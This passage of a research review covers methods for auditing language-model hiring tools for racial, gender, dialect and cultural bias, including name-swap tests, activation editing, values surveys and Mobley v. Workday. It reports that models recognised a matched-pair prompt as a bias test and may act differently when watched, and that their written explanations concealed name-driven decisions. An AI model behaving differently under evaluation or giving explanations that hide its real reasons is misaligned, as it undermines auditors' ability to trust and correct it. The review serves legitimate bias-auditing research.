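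Some pairs may also split by chance. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and Keita and colleagues note that identical requests can return different outputs. An auditor should send some applications twice without changing anything. If 4% of the answers change, finding that a similar share of pairs split is not evidence that names matter. Random changes favour each group about equally often, so they widen the interval without creating a gap.

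### What a name isolates

Since everything else in a pair is identical, a gap larger than chance would explain must come from the names. But names also hint at class, education and citizenship, so a preference for Emily over Lakisha may be partly a preference for one social class over another. Using many names reduces the risk that a few odd ones drive the result, but it cannot remove a class difference that runs through the whole list. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names for each combination of race and gender, each on at most 12 résumés.

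The test also depends on whether the model connects the cue with the group. Keita and colleagues added memberships and languages to the names, then asked four models which group each applicant belonged to. The models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for Native American versions and 8% for White ones. Most of the other answers were that the group couldn't be determined. A gap between "Black" and "White" résumés may therefore be a gap between a Black applicant and one of no stated race.

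Real applicants reveal themselves through much more than a name, so auditors have reason to change several cues at once. But then they can't tell which cue mattered. Keita and colleagues separated the cues in 300 résumés by independently varying the heading (name, title and pronouns) and the adjectives describing the applicant. When the models played a regular recruiter, a male heading raised the estimated salary in three of the four. When they played a senior expert, the heading mattered in only one. Stereotypically male adjectives raised the estimate every time. Where the heading had a detectable effect, it explained between a third and three fifths of the original gap in estimated salary, and the rest came from wording that a woman could also have used.

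A matched-pair test also does not check whether a tool's decisions are correct. A tool that rejected people at random would pass on average, and so would one that gave lower scores for a dialect or a modest cover letter, if the auditor used the same text in both versions.

### Why the audits disagree

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that racial and gender gaps reversed direction between model generations. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by more than the 1.6-point gap that a field experiment had found at 108 large American companies, and it favoured men by 1.9 points. No later model significantly favoured White names or men. Nine of the 13 favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, and most favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.8 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant racial or gender gap. The researchers suggest that developers' later training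 first overcorrected the bias in the original text and then improved, but they did not test this explanation.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks also found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no gaps. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, consumer credit and emergency patients to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each field, they took 12 profiles and put 40 names on each. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black-named candidates 0.2 points less often than White-named ones, with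 an interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more.

In lending, the models approved 56% of applications, with no significant gap for any group. The rankings were less precise, so the study could have missed a penalty of up to about 0.13 of a place. By contrast, in an earlier study from 2024, Donald Bowen and colleagues gave language models real mortgage applications labelled with a race. They estimated that Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than White applicants for the same chance of approval. Vohra and Ravikiran used newer models and signalled race only through names, and either difference could explain why they found no significant gap.

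| Audit | What differed between versions | What the models produced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Name | Yes or no to an interview | 2023 model favoured White names and men; later ones favoured Black names and women, or neither |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns, memberships, adjectives | Salary estimate | 1% to 2.8% higher for men |
| Karvonen and Marks | Name and pronouns, with a real company's description in the prompt | Yes or no to an interview | Up to 12 points for Black and female candidates |
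| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Rating, yes or no, ranking | None significant |

The age of the models explains only part of this. None of the models from 2024 or later in the interview audit significantly favoured men, yet GPT-4o-mini, released in July 2024, estimated $899 more for the male versions in Keita and colleagues' study. The question put to the model may matter more. A model that estimates a salary is predicting what somebody would be paid, and men are paid more on average, whereas a model deciding whether to offer an interview has no going rate to predict.

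The models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them one profile under four names and later asked what the request was for, 89% of the open-ended answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models had ranked the four candidates equal every time, but they did the same when the only difference was a hobby, so the ties may reflect the identical qualifications. The researchers then hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and the models called this a bias test only 2% of the time. They still found no racial gap, and in hiring the data ruled out a ranking penalty larger than about a twentieth of a place.

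Faulty audits account for some of the disagreement too. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran at first found a difference of 0.32 rating points against Black names. Their sample had accidentally paired those names with weaker applications, and when they compared names on the same applications, the difference was 0.01. They also tested their method by planting known disparities in the data. It recovered a disparity of 0.50 almost exactly but could not reliably detect one of 0.10, so their result is stronger evidence against large gaps than against small ones.

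### Realistic prompts bring the gap back

Researchers had reported that a sentence or two against discrimination could remove racial and gender gaps. Karvonen and Marks reproduced that finding, then made the task more like real hiring. They used 111 real résumés from information technology and gave every model one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a legal reminder to a long statement that favouring any group was wrong. With a plain prompt, the gaps were about 2 points or less.

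The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points, under the same anti-bias instructions as before. The gap in Mistral Small, which anyone can download, rose from 2 points to 11. Asking the commercial models to write a short explanation before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of applicants. The gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction.

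Deleting the passages on Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds made little difference, though they might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

Part of the explanation may simply be that the models became more selective. With the plain prompt, the four downloadable models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, so a slight preference for one group could change few decisions. With the added context, they accepted between 40% and 83%, and more candidates were close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the decision. Selectivity can't be the whole cause, because Vohra and Ravikiran's models shortlisted only 56% of applicants and showed no gap. But it gives employers a reason to test a tool at the acceptance rate they use.

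Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and none of the written explanations mentioned either. One résumé described an IT specialist with a career in the military. The candidate got an interview under the name Tamika Williams, and the explanation was that the core skills were transferable. Under the name Todd Baker, the candidate was rejected, partly because most of the experience was in government and the military. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would probably have found it sensible. Asking a model for reasons can still help to catch factual mistakes, but only comparing versions of the same résumé reveals this kind of bias.

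### Editing what the model encodes

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. Each layer of a language model turns every fragment of text it reads into a long list of numbers, called an activation, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Texts that suggest a Black person and texts that suggest a White person tend to land in slightly different parts of that space, and an arrow from the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other gives a direction for race.

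To find the arrow, the researchers ran each model on short invented scenarios, such as credit decisions, that differed in the person's race or gender. They averaged the activations for each group, took the difference between the averages and rescaled it to allow for how much each number normally varies. Shortening the result to length 1 gives the direction u. The target b is the halfway point between the two averages, measured along u. When the model later reads a résumé, the edit replaces each activation v with

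v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is how far v lies along the arrow. If the arrow pointed due east on a map, the edit would move every point to the same longitude and leave its latitude alone.

For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, both of which vary equally, and the averages for the two groups are (2, 2) and (5, 6). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives u as (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie 2.8 and 7.8 along the arrow, so b is their midpoint, 5.3. A résumé at (4, 7) lies 8.0 along it, which is 2.7 too far. Subtracting 2.7 × (0.6, 0.8) moves the résumé to (2.38, 4.84), which lies 5.3 along. Every other résumé also ends up at 5.3, so this direction no longer separates the two groups. The researchers made the same correction for gender and applied both corrections in every layer.

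In the four downloadable models, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and never above 2.5. This result is impressive because the arrows came from invented scenarios in a different format from the real résumés used in the test. Scores on a standard exam of language models' general ability fell by less than half a point for two models, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma-3 12B. Moving each point to the halfway mark along the arrow was also safer than setting its position to zero, a simpler method that left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

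The edit can also change how many people get an interview. Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before it and 67% afterwards, a rise of 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but the edit evidently altered something else too. The largest racial gap in that test was 11 points, and even if the gender gap had been just as large, raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would have added only about 11 points to the average. The study has no data on who would have done the job well, so we can't tell whether the extra interviews were good decisions.

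The edit removes only information that lies along a single direction, so it may miss race if the model encodes it in a more complicated pattern. It also removes any useful information along that direction. The formula subtracts the race and gender corrections together, so unless their directions are at right angles, each correction slightly disturbs the other. The study covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and every further group needs its own direction. Most importantly for employers, the method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents GPT or Claude through the internet can't use it unless the developer offers it.

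### Instructions, redaction and cleaner text

An employer that pays to use another company's model still controls the model's input. Anti-bias instructions take little effort to add and may help, but given Karvonen and Marks's findings, employers should test the exact prompt they use before assuming that the instructions work. They should test again if they change the job description or set a stricter quota.

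Deleting names guarantees that they can't affect the score, which no instruction can do, but other clues remain. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured members from two historically Black colleges, Howard University and Morehouse College, over members from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. The internal edit reduced this gap too, which suggests that the models were responding to race and not only to the colleges' reputations. Redaction also leaves differences in the answers themselves, and Rao and colleagues found lower scores for Indian interview transcripts even after redaction.

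Developers can also clean the training text. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, built a pipeline that does this for gender, religion and age. A language model helps list the words that refer to each group, and the pipeline uses these lists to measure how often each group appears. It then filters out sentences that express stereotypes, and finally balances the groups by adding copies of sentences with the group words swapped. Keeping the copies grammatical and true is harder, since swapping the pronouns in a sentence about a pope or a pregnancy can make it false.

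The pipeline reduced both stereotypes and unequal representation in the text. But when Görge and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the cleaned text, the models did not consistently do better on tests of bias. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. One likely reason is that fine-tuning adds a little clean text to a model already trained on a vast amount of ordinary text. The problem may also lie in the tests. Fine-tuning on any text can shift a model's scores, so the fair comparison is with the same model fine-tuned on the uncleaned text, which earlier studies often left out. Cleaning may work better when a developer does it before the original training, but employers can't wait for that. For a rented model, redacting names and retesting the whole prompt is more dependable.

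### Favouring the first résumé, or the model's own prose

Some errors are unrelated to protected groups. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked for a ranking of four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 of a place on average. This was about twice the largest demographic effect in the same task, but the difference between the two was within the margin of error.

A model that favors certain positions in a list can end up favoring certain ethnic groups. If the employer's screening tool lists applicants alphabetically, the same surnames benefit every time, and surnames are not spread evenly across ethnic groups. Shuffling the list for each request spreads the advantage among applicants. When comparing candidates in pairs, the employer can ask the model twice, reversing the order the second time, and count contradictory answers as a tie. This becomes expensive, because 100 applicants form 4,950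 pairs and need 9,900 requests. Scoring each application separately takes 100 requests and avoids the ordering problem, but the scores may not separate close candidates as well.

Language models also tend to prefer their own writing. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models rated their own summaries above those of other models and people, and that the preference grew when the researchers trained a model to recognise its own writing. In 2025 Jiannan Xu and colleagues simulated hiring for 24 occupations and found that candidates who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were between 23% and 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. Simple measures aimed at the models' ability to recognise their own text cut the bias by more than half.

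Some jobs require careful writing, and a model may improve a clumsy résumé, so a preference for polished text isn't always an error. A preference for text written by one company's model over another's is harder to defend. Applicants can't know which model will screen their applications, and those who guess correctly gain an advantage unrelated to the work. An auditor can detect this preference with a matched-pair test in which several models and a person each write a résumé from the same facts.

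### Mobley v. Workday

Researchers can send a language model as many invented applications as they can afford, but rejected applicants usually have only a rejection email. This has been a central difficulty in the main American lawsuit over AI screening, which Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed against the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and was rejected each time. The radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that some rejections allegedly arrived within hours, and that the plaintiffs believe Morehouse College on his résumé could have indicated his race. Karvonen and Marks's models favoured Morehouse, but they were not Workday's tools, so the result neither supports nor undermines his claim.

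Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the case continue on disparate impact. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to pursue the age claim collectively. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that common evidence could settle whether the system had a disparate impact on that group, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. An amended complaint in March 2026 added the allegation that the tools used cues less obvious than names, namely employment gaps and medical leave, which can reveal a disability (HR Dive, 2026).

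In June 2026 Judge Lin let claims against Workday under California law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law Workday can be liable for its own part in screening, even though its customers do the hiring. Lin dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim because the plaintiff had added it without permission, and she struck out a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff. In July she refused to let the company immediately appeal her ruling that the age law covers disparate impact, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

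None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates, or whether the other claims can proceed as a class action. The plaintiffs asked for class status in September. They say applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting system in 2024. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings. Workday argues that it "made none of the decisions", that each employer switches on and configures the features separately, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people in the age group. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the records contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

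The point about configuration has some force, because a tool's gap between groups can change with its instructions and context. It also counts against any vendor that uses a single clean audit to reassure all its customers. Workday's other comparison is weaker. The company says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. Most applications to any employer end that way, so such reports can't reveal a difference of a few points. Running matched applications through the features as employers had configured them would provide much better evidence. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

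## Identifying cultural bias in knowledge, language and values

A matched-pair test of names leaves most cultural bias undetected. The employer's screening tool might not recognise a *technikum* as a Polish technical secondary school, might treat Nigerian English as careless English, or might treat deference to a manager as a lack of initiative. These are faults of knowledge, language and values, and each needs its own test. To test knowledge, an auditor asks the model questions whose answers local people can confirm. To test language, the auditor presents the same content in two languages or dialects and compares the results. To test values, the auditor compares the model's answers to survey questions with a population's answers. This last comparison is the hardest to interpret because a question about respect for authority, unlike one about a diploma, has no right answer.

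### Local knowledge

Developers have often tested models' knowledge in other languages by translating American tests. *Global MMLU* (2024) examined one of the most widely used, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions called MMLU. It found that 28% of the questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that the vast majority of the questions about geography concern North America and Europe. Translation doesn't change what the questions are about, so a high score on a Swahili version shows that a model can read Swahili, but not that it has much knowledge of East Africa.

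*Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) describes two remedies. In Global MMLU, annotators labeled each question as culturally sensitive or not, so that developers can report the two scores separately. The INCLUDE benchmark takes its questions from local exams instead of translating foreign ones. But exams don't cover everything people know about their own country. CulturalBench, which *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) describes, has 1,696 questions on subjects such as food and greetings in 45 regions. People answered 92.4% of them correctly, while the models of the time scored between 28.7% and 61.5%. Current models would probably do better, but *CulturALL* (2026) argues that a model also has to apply what it knows in realistic situations. For example, the screening tool might correctly state that applicants in some country credit their team out of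 politeness, and still mark them down for it.

A model's fluent writing can hide gaps in its knowledge. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on factual questions originally written in 11 languages rather than translated into them. The models often answered unfamiliar questions with high confidence, and looking up information sometimes helped only a little. A recruiter who reads a fluent Polish summary of an application therefore cannot be sure that the model understood the qualifications in it.

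When a model does badly in a local language, it may lack the facts or handle the language poorly. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) can separate these causes by comparing questions that need local knowledge with questions that don't, in both the local language and English. It covers 79 models and 14 languages. For example, a model might answer 80% of the general questions correctly in English and 65% in the local language, but 50% of the local-knowledge questions in both. Those equal scores could hide two opposing effects. If poor command of the language lowers the model's score by 15 points on the local-knowledge questions too, then asking them in the local language must also raise it by about 15 points, perhaps because the model learned those facts from local texts.

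Norms differ by degree between societies, so a model can get the direction of a difference right but its size wrong. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four leading models' estimates of norms in concrete everyday situations with people's own answers. The differences the models estimated between societies were less than half the measured size. For example, if people in two countries rated a behaviour 2 and 4 on average, such a model might estimate 2.6 and 3.4. Prompting in the local language helped modestly. The human answers came from convenience samples rather than nationally representative ones, which weakens the comparison, although restricting the samples to students hardly changed the averages.

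### The same content in another dialect

Sociolinguists have long studied prejudice about speech with the "matched guise" technique, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted it for language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English, and put them into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be". They then recorded the probability that the model gave to adjectives like "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word. For each adjective, the strength of the association is the average over all pairs of

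log [ P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | Standard American English) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, the log ratio is log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the word more with the dialect.

Twelve language model versions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with more negative traits than Americans had attributed to Black people in any comparable experiment since 1933. They also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of other defendants. When sentencing defendants for murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of the others. Yet when researchers asked about African Americans directly,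 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

Those models are obsolete, but newer ones show the same pattern. In early 2026, Törnberg tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026). All 19 were less likely to judge the writer of a short introduction hireable when it was in African American English, with an average drop of 30.5 percentage points. The same models favoured applicants with Black names by 3.1 points and those with Arab names by 7.6. An audit that changed only names would therefore have found no bias against Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the most visible kind of discrimination, which is plausible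 but untested.

If a job requires Standard English, that could justify testing applicants' writing, but not inferring that they are less intelligent, as 16 of the 19 models did. The size of the penalty is less certain, because the hireability result comes from 15 pairs of texts in which Törnberg systematically used features of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of these features produced stronger stereotypes, so an applicant who used only one or two in a cover letter would probably face a smaller penalty.

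How the tool compares applicants also matters. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits on a scale from 1 to 5. The models saw the two versions either separately or together. The researchers measured the gap for each trait with Cohen's d:

d = average difference in rating / standard deviation of the differences

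With DeepSeek-V3, the gap (d) was on average 52% larger when the model received both versions together, and the other two models also showed larger gaps on most traits. An employer that compares applicants in pairs to choose between close candidates may therefore increase the penalty for dialect.

The training data may be part of the cause. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), filters that clean training text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets. Reward models, which score answers during preference training, also tend to rate text in the dialect lower. Kondapally and colleagues cite research by Bui and colleagues that also found dialect bias in German, where models attached more negative traits to certain dialects than to Standard German.

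An auditor can run the same test with two languages, for example by scoring a Polish cover letter and its English translation. The translation may be better or worse written than the original, so bilingual readers should first check that the two are equally good.

### Placing a model on a map of values

Most research on models' values borrows questions from the World Values Survey, which interviews large representative samples in 120 countries and territories. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) combined it with a similar European survey and used ten questions, about trust, God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and other subjects. Political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had used the same questions to draw a map of the world's cultures. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress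 economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include gender equality and tolerance of foreigners. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values.

To place a model on the map, the researchers first express each answer as a number of standard deviations above or below the average human answer, z. They then combine the ten results with weights estimated from the human data:

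x = 1.81 × (w₁z₁ + … + w₁₀z₁₀) + 0.38

A second set of weights gives the vertical position, y. The measure of cultural bias towards a country is the straight-line distance between the model and that country:

d = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

Tao and colleagues asked five GPT models to answer as "an average human being", or one of nine similar descriptions, and averaged the positions. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and farthest from Jordan, at 4.10. All five models expressed values like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The cause could be the training text, the people who rated answers in preference training or the use of English prompts.

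Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. The ten models they could place all fell on the self-expression side of the map, but a developer's country was a poor guide to a model's exact position. GPT-4o, at (3.66, 0.18), was 0.83 from the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B, at (3.38, −0.60), and 2.39 from another American model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at (1.28, 0.39).

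Such positions are also fragile. Making the instructions friendly or combative instead of neutral moved one model, Mistral-7B, by as much as 2.41, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude. To see how often this matters, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

(variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). This undermines claims that one model is more Japanese or more Swedish than another, but not the finding that they all lean the same way. For example, if every model answers about 9 on a ten-point scale, the models' averages differ by 0.3, and each model's own answers vary by 0.5, the ratio is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, yet all the models are far from a country whose average is 2.

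Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place two models because the models refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1-8B would not discuss whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable, and AceGPT, which its developers trained for Arabic speakers, refused a question about national pride. These are among the questions that best distinguish cultures, so leaving them out distorts the result. The prompts were all in English, which may have added to the problem for AceGPT.

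Assigning a model an occupation can also shift its answers. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the same questions as members of 234 occupations. The answers for most fields of work stayed in the Western part of the map, but those for accounting and insurance moved towards the secular side and those for religion towards the traditional side. Screening prompts often tell a model to act as a hiring manager, so an audit that has it answer as "an average human being" may not reflect how the screening tool behaves.

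### Do the measured values belong to the model?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenged three assumptions behind this kind of research. *Stability* means that a model's cultural leaning doesn't depend on how the test presents its questions. *Extrapolability* means that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. *Steerability* means that a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people from a given culture. They tested all three assumptions on five of the best models at the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

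The stability test used 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered on a four-point scale. The researchers reversed the order of the answer options or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number, neither of which changes the question's meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries' answers was 0.114, about a third of a step on the four-point scale. The format changes often moved the models' answers by more than that. Listing "very important" last instead of first could therefore make a model's answers resemble those of a different country.

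Khan and colleagues also ran a hiring test, which measures preferences through decisions instead of stated opinions. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters from the technology sector in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, to create 100 pairs for each of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture. The five models then either chose a letter from each pair or rated how likely they were to select each candidate. The researchers changed four details of the test to check whether the models' preferences changed too.

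| Change to the test | Dimensions with a significant change | Dimension with the largest significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters instead of rating each one | 3 of 6 | Indulgence or restraint |
| Using a scale of four, five or six points | 5 of 6 | Indulgence or restraint |
| Acting as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 3 of 6 | Long-term or short-term orientation |
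| Giving reasons before the rating | 3 of 6 | Long-term or short-term orientation |

The choice between individualist and collectivist letters most closely resembles the screening tool's problem with modest applicants. The choice changed significantly with the model's role and the number of points on the scale, but not with the other two details. A tool in use can still be culturally biased, because an employer normally runs one prompt with one scale, and applicants who lose under that prompt don't benefit from another that would have favoured them.

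In the extrapolability test, each model answered Hofstede's survey on behalf of 13 countries, making 65 in all, and a program grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions. The researchers then repeated the grouping with fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the groups matched the originals little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the problem is partly the assumption that a few questions can represent a culture.

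The steerability test had the models answer questions as people from each of the 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.1 times the average distance between two countries, and with prompts optimised by software it was 1.9 times. On this measure, the answers of people from a random foreign country would be closer to Nigerians' answers than those of a model told to answer as a Nigerian. Part of the gap may arise because a model has to choose a whole number, while a country's average can fall between two. If the average is 2.5, the model has to choose 2 or 3, and either is 0.17 away on the scale from 0 to 1, which is already more than 0.114.

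Tao and colleagues had more success with persona prompts. When they told GPT-4o where its imagined respondent was born and lived, its average distance from 107 countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57. But they measured the distance between positions on a two-dimensional map, where errors on separate questions can cancel out. The results also varied by country. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland.

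Khan and colleagues showed how much a test's design can affect its results. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose which human lives to save, and reported that it valued lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues removed the neutral option from their own scale, GPT-4o again preferred some countries. When they restored it, the model chose "no preference" for every pair among 11 countries. They concluded that the apparent hierarchy may have been a product of the forced choice. This is a good reason for caution about claims of deep-seated values, but forced choices also occur in practice. A tool that must fill ten interview places from 500 applications has to prefer some applicants to others.

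### Repairing the surveys

A newer criticism of the statistics is that most studies compare a model with a population one question at a time, as if the answers were unrelated. Suppose half of a country's people support both a bigger role for religion and mothers staying at home with young children, while the other half support neither. In another country, half support only the first and half support only the second. Each position has 50% support in both countries, but their politics would be very different.

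*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) measures how strongly answers to different questions correlate, using 143 questions from the World Values Survey and four small models. On the paper's measure, these patterns of correlation differed by 0.64 to 0.95 between pairs of countries and by 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people. Mistral's average answers were the closest to those of Americans, but its answers to different questions were too consistent with one another. The measure treats each run of a model as a separate person, which is debatable because the models were not prompted to represent different people.

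Results also depend on decoding, the method used to choose each word. Many studies use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, while chatbots more often use sampling, which picks words partly at random. When Mistral gave reasons before each answer, its mean squared difference from the American averages was 0.188 with greedy decoding and 0.022 with sampling. For comparison, the difference was 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Depending on the decoding method, the same model could thus appear nearly as close to the American averages as Britain or further from them than any country in the comparison.

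Researchers who want to keep using surveys have proposed several fixes. Libovický recommends asking for reasons before answers, drawing at least 100 samples and reporting several measures. Nguyen and Ahmad propose publishing the uncertainty of each position, choosing the prompts in advance and discarding questions with a noise ratio above 1. Discarding those questions would remove a median of four of the ten for each model, and a map based on the remaining six would differ from the one used to place the countries. Khan and colleagues suggest registering a study's design before running it and inviting others to try to overturn its result. They don't regard survey comparisons as worthless. Similar problems affect political questionnaires.

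Better surveys can't establish that a model acts on its answers. Tao and colleagues point out that people's responses to value surveys correlate with their behaviour, but caution against assuming the same of models. Running a matched pair of cover letters through the employer's actual prompt is more informative about the screening tool than any number of survey questions about God and national pride.

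### Whose norms should count?

Even an accurate measurement of how far a model's answers are from a country's average doesn't show that the model should be closer to it. If half of a population rates the acceptability of homosexuality 1 out of 10 and the other half rates it 10, the average is 5.5. A model that answered 5 or 6 would be very close to that average, but nobody in the country would share its view. The national average may also differ from the views of the people the model is used to assess. Applicants for a software job in Amman, for example, are probably younger and better educated than the average Jordanian adult. Fine-tuning a model on national averages would train it towards both errors.

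Surveys can also give conflicting results about what people value. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied models that attribute values to people in pictures. To check the results against human data, they compared two large surveys on six moral themes in the 15 countries that both covered. The surveys produced similar country rankings on only three themes: authority, loyalty and sanctity. Language models had sorted the questions into themes, which may explain some of the disagreement. The researchers dropped the other three themes, a sensible precaution that isn't possible with a single survey. They also found errors specific to pictures of Middle Eastern people, which an average over everyone would have hidden.

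The more serious difficulty is that local norms include local prejudices. Part of GPT-4o's distance from Jordan reflects attitudes to homosexuality, and the model would have to express less tolerance to reduce that distance. If most people in a country think that mothers of young children should stay at home, a screening tool that matched their views might reject mothers. An employer can reasonably use local norms to interpret what applicants write without having to adopt local opinions about who deserves a job. For example, it can avoid assuming that applicants who credit their team have achieved little themselves. This distinction isn't always clear. An employer that wants staff to challenge their managers will disadvantage applicants from places where that is rude, and a survey can't show whether the job requires it.

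The people who define and measure bias also come mainly from a few countries. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, analysed 692 papers on AI bias and found that 48.7% had a first author in the United States. The figure was 58.3% for general work on fairness, which supplies many of the definitions and benchmarks that other fields use. India, the largest contributor among the underrepresented regions, had 20 first-authored papers, compared with 337 for the United States. Shrestha and colleagues use eye contact as an example of what research from so few countries can miss. Many Western interviewers take it for confidence, but in Japan it can seem disrespectful. Törnberg warns of a similar limit in his experiments, where the names and dialect carry American meanings, so the tests can't show which accents, surnames or turns of phrase would count against an applicant in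 Nepal or Peru.

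## Filtering cultural bias without flattening differences

Suppose the employer's tests show that its screening tool doesn't recognise a *technikum* and marks down cover letters that credit a team. The employer could name the applicant's country in the prompt, give the tool local reference material, or switch to a model with more local training. Each can make the output more local, but some also make people within a country, or across countries, look more alike.

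### Naming the country

Naming a country can help because models often have local knowledge that they don't use by default. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, as in America, but it correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) compared questions in a country's language that didn't name the country with English questions that began "I live in" and the country's name. Naming the country usually raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. A single local word, such as a dish or a currency, had much of the same effect. Job applications are full of such words, so naming the country may help a screening tool less than it helps a chatbot.

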